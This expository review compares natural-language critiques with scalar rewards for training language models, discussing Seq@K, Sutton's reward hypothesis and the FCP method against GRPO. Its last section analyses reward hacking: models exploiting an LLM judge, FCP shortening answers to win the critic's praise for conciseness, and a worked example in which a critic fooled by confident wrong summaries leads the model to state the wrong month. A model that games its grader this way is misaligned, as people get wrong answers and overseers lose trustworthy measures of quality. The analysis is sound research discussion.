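Adding error messages to a successful program hardly changed the teacher's accuracy, but it raised the student's by 5.7 points. How much feedback improves the next attempt therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it helps training. One likely reason is that error messages are available even for problems the model has never solved, when there is no successful program to show.

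Here too, the text supplied facts that a pass-or-fail score lacks. An error message could give the type of error, the line where it occurred and the input that caused it. The comparison didn't include a teacher that was told only that the program had failed, so it doesn't measure what these details add.

### Words without new information

*Seq@K* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of language from that of information. Models attempted a task several times, with feedback between attempts. On DKR, a benchmark that grades answers against a rubric, the critic wrote critiques either with or without access to the rubric.

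On this benchmark, critiques written without the grader's rubric helped models meet about as many of the missed criteria as independent retries or a bare message that the attempt had failed. Critiques written with the rubric helped much more.

A simple verdict can be enough when the model can find the problem itself. On two coding benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher with five successive attempts and pass-or-fail feedback than with five independent attempts. On DKR, the same kind of feedback added only 1 point on average across six models. A model can often work out why a program crashed, but guessing an unstated requirement in a rubric is much harder.

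### Are scalar rewards dispensable?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) is that all goals and purposes can be described as maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal that an agent receives. Luo and colleagues respond that early reinforcement learning needed such a signal because its algorithms could only use numbers. Language models already understand comments, so scores may no longer be necessary. They consider interaction with an environment the essential part of reinforcement learning. They add that earlier critics of the hypothesis, such as Skalse and Abate (2022), offered counterexamples but no alternative method.

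Whether a learner has to receive a score is a separate question from whether a scalar can describe its goal. In Xu and colleagues' theory, the learner reads only text, but a hidden scalar reward still defines success. A method that learns without seeing scores therefore doesn't refute the idea that a scalar can describe every goal.

FCP's mathematics supports this distinction. Its target policy for a favourable comment maximises a scalar reward, the log-probability that the critic would write that comment, minus a KL penalty. In the library example, the critic writes "Accurate and clear" with probability 0.60 after the May summary and 0.05 after the March one, so the rewards are about −0.51 and −3.00. Reinforcement learning with those two rewards and the KL penalty would choose the May summary 75% of the time, as FCP's posterior does.

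This is a good reply to the claim that FCP has left reward maximisation behind, but it proves less than it seems to. Almost any target policy $\pi^*$ is the solution to such a problem if the reward is defined as

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The reference policy only has to give some probability to every answer that $\pi^*$ might produce. Imitating a poet could count as maximising a scalar in this sense, though nobody would normally describe it that way. The reply also uses a different reward for each comment. A single FCP model can respond to requests for concise answers, correct answers or answers with code, whereas an ordinary reward model gives each answer one score for all purposes.

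FCP only matched GRPO's final accuracy in maths. On IFEval, a test of following instructions that neither method trained for, FCP scored 39.0% and GRPO 38.5%. FCP would have needed a clear lead to show that words teach more than scores. Equal performance would be enough to show that scores are unnecessary, but the experiment still used correct answers and scores to select its training data and favourable comments.

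That test may also have been unfavourable to words, because the critic's coarse comments contained little more than a few scores would.

### Do words prevent reward hacking?

GPT-5-nano gave FCP's answers lower scores than GRPO's, although accuracy was similar. Luo and colleagues cite this as evidence that FCP avoids reward hacking. Scores for both methods rose sharply at first, and the gap in scores appeared only later in training. Both methods reached their highest accuracy within about 30 online steps.

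GRPO was trained to raise the judge's scores and FCP was not, so GRPO should score higher even without exploiting any flaw in the judge. The scores also measured overall quality, and GRPO's answers may have been clearer or better organised. Stronger evidence of exploitation would be scores that rose while accuracy fell, or independent readers who found GRPO's answers no better.

FCP had a similar problem when praise for conciseness made its answers shorter and shorter. Its loss contained no score, but the model still learned to produce more of what the critic praised.

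Using words doesn't remove this risk, as the formula for FCP's target shows. Suppose the March summaries sound so confident that the critic writes "Accurate and clear" after 30% of them instead of 5%. The products in the posterior become 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12 for May and 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 for March. A model that matched FCP's target would then write the wrong month two thirds of the time when asked for an accurate summary.
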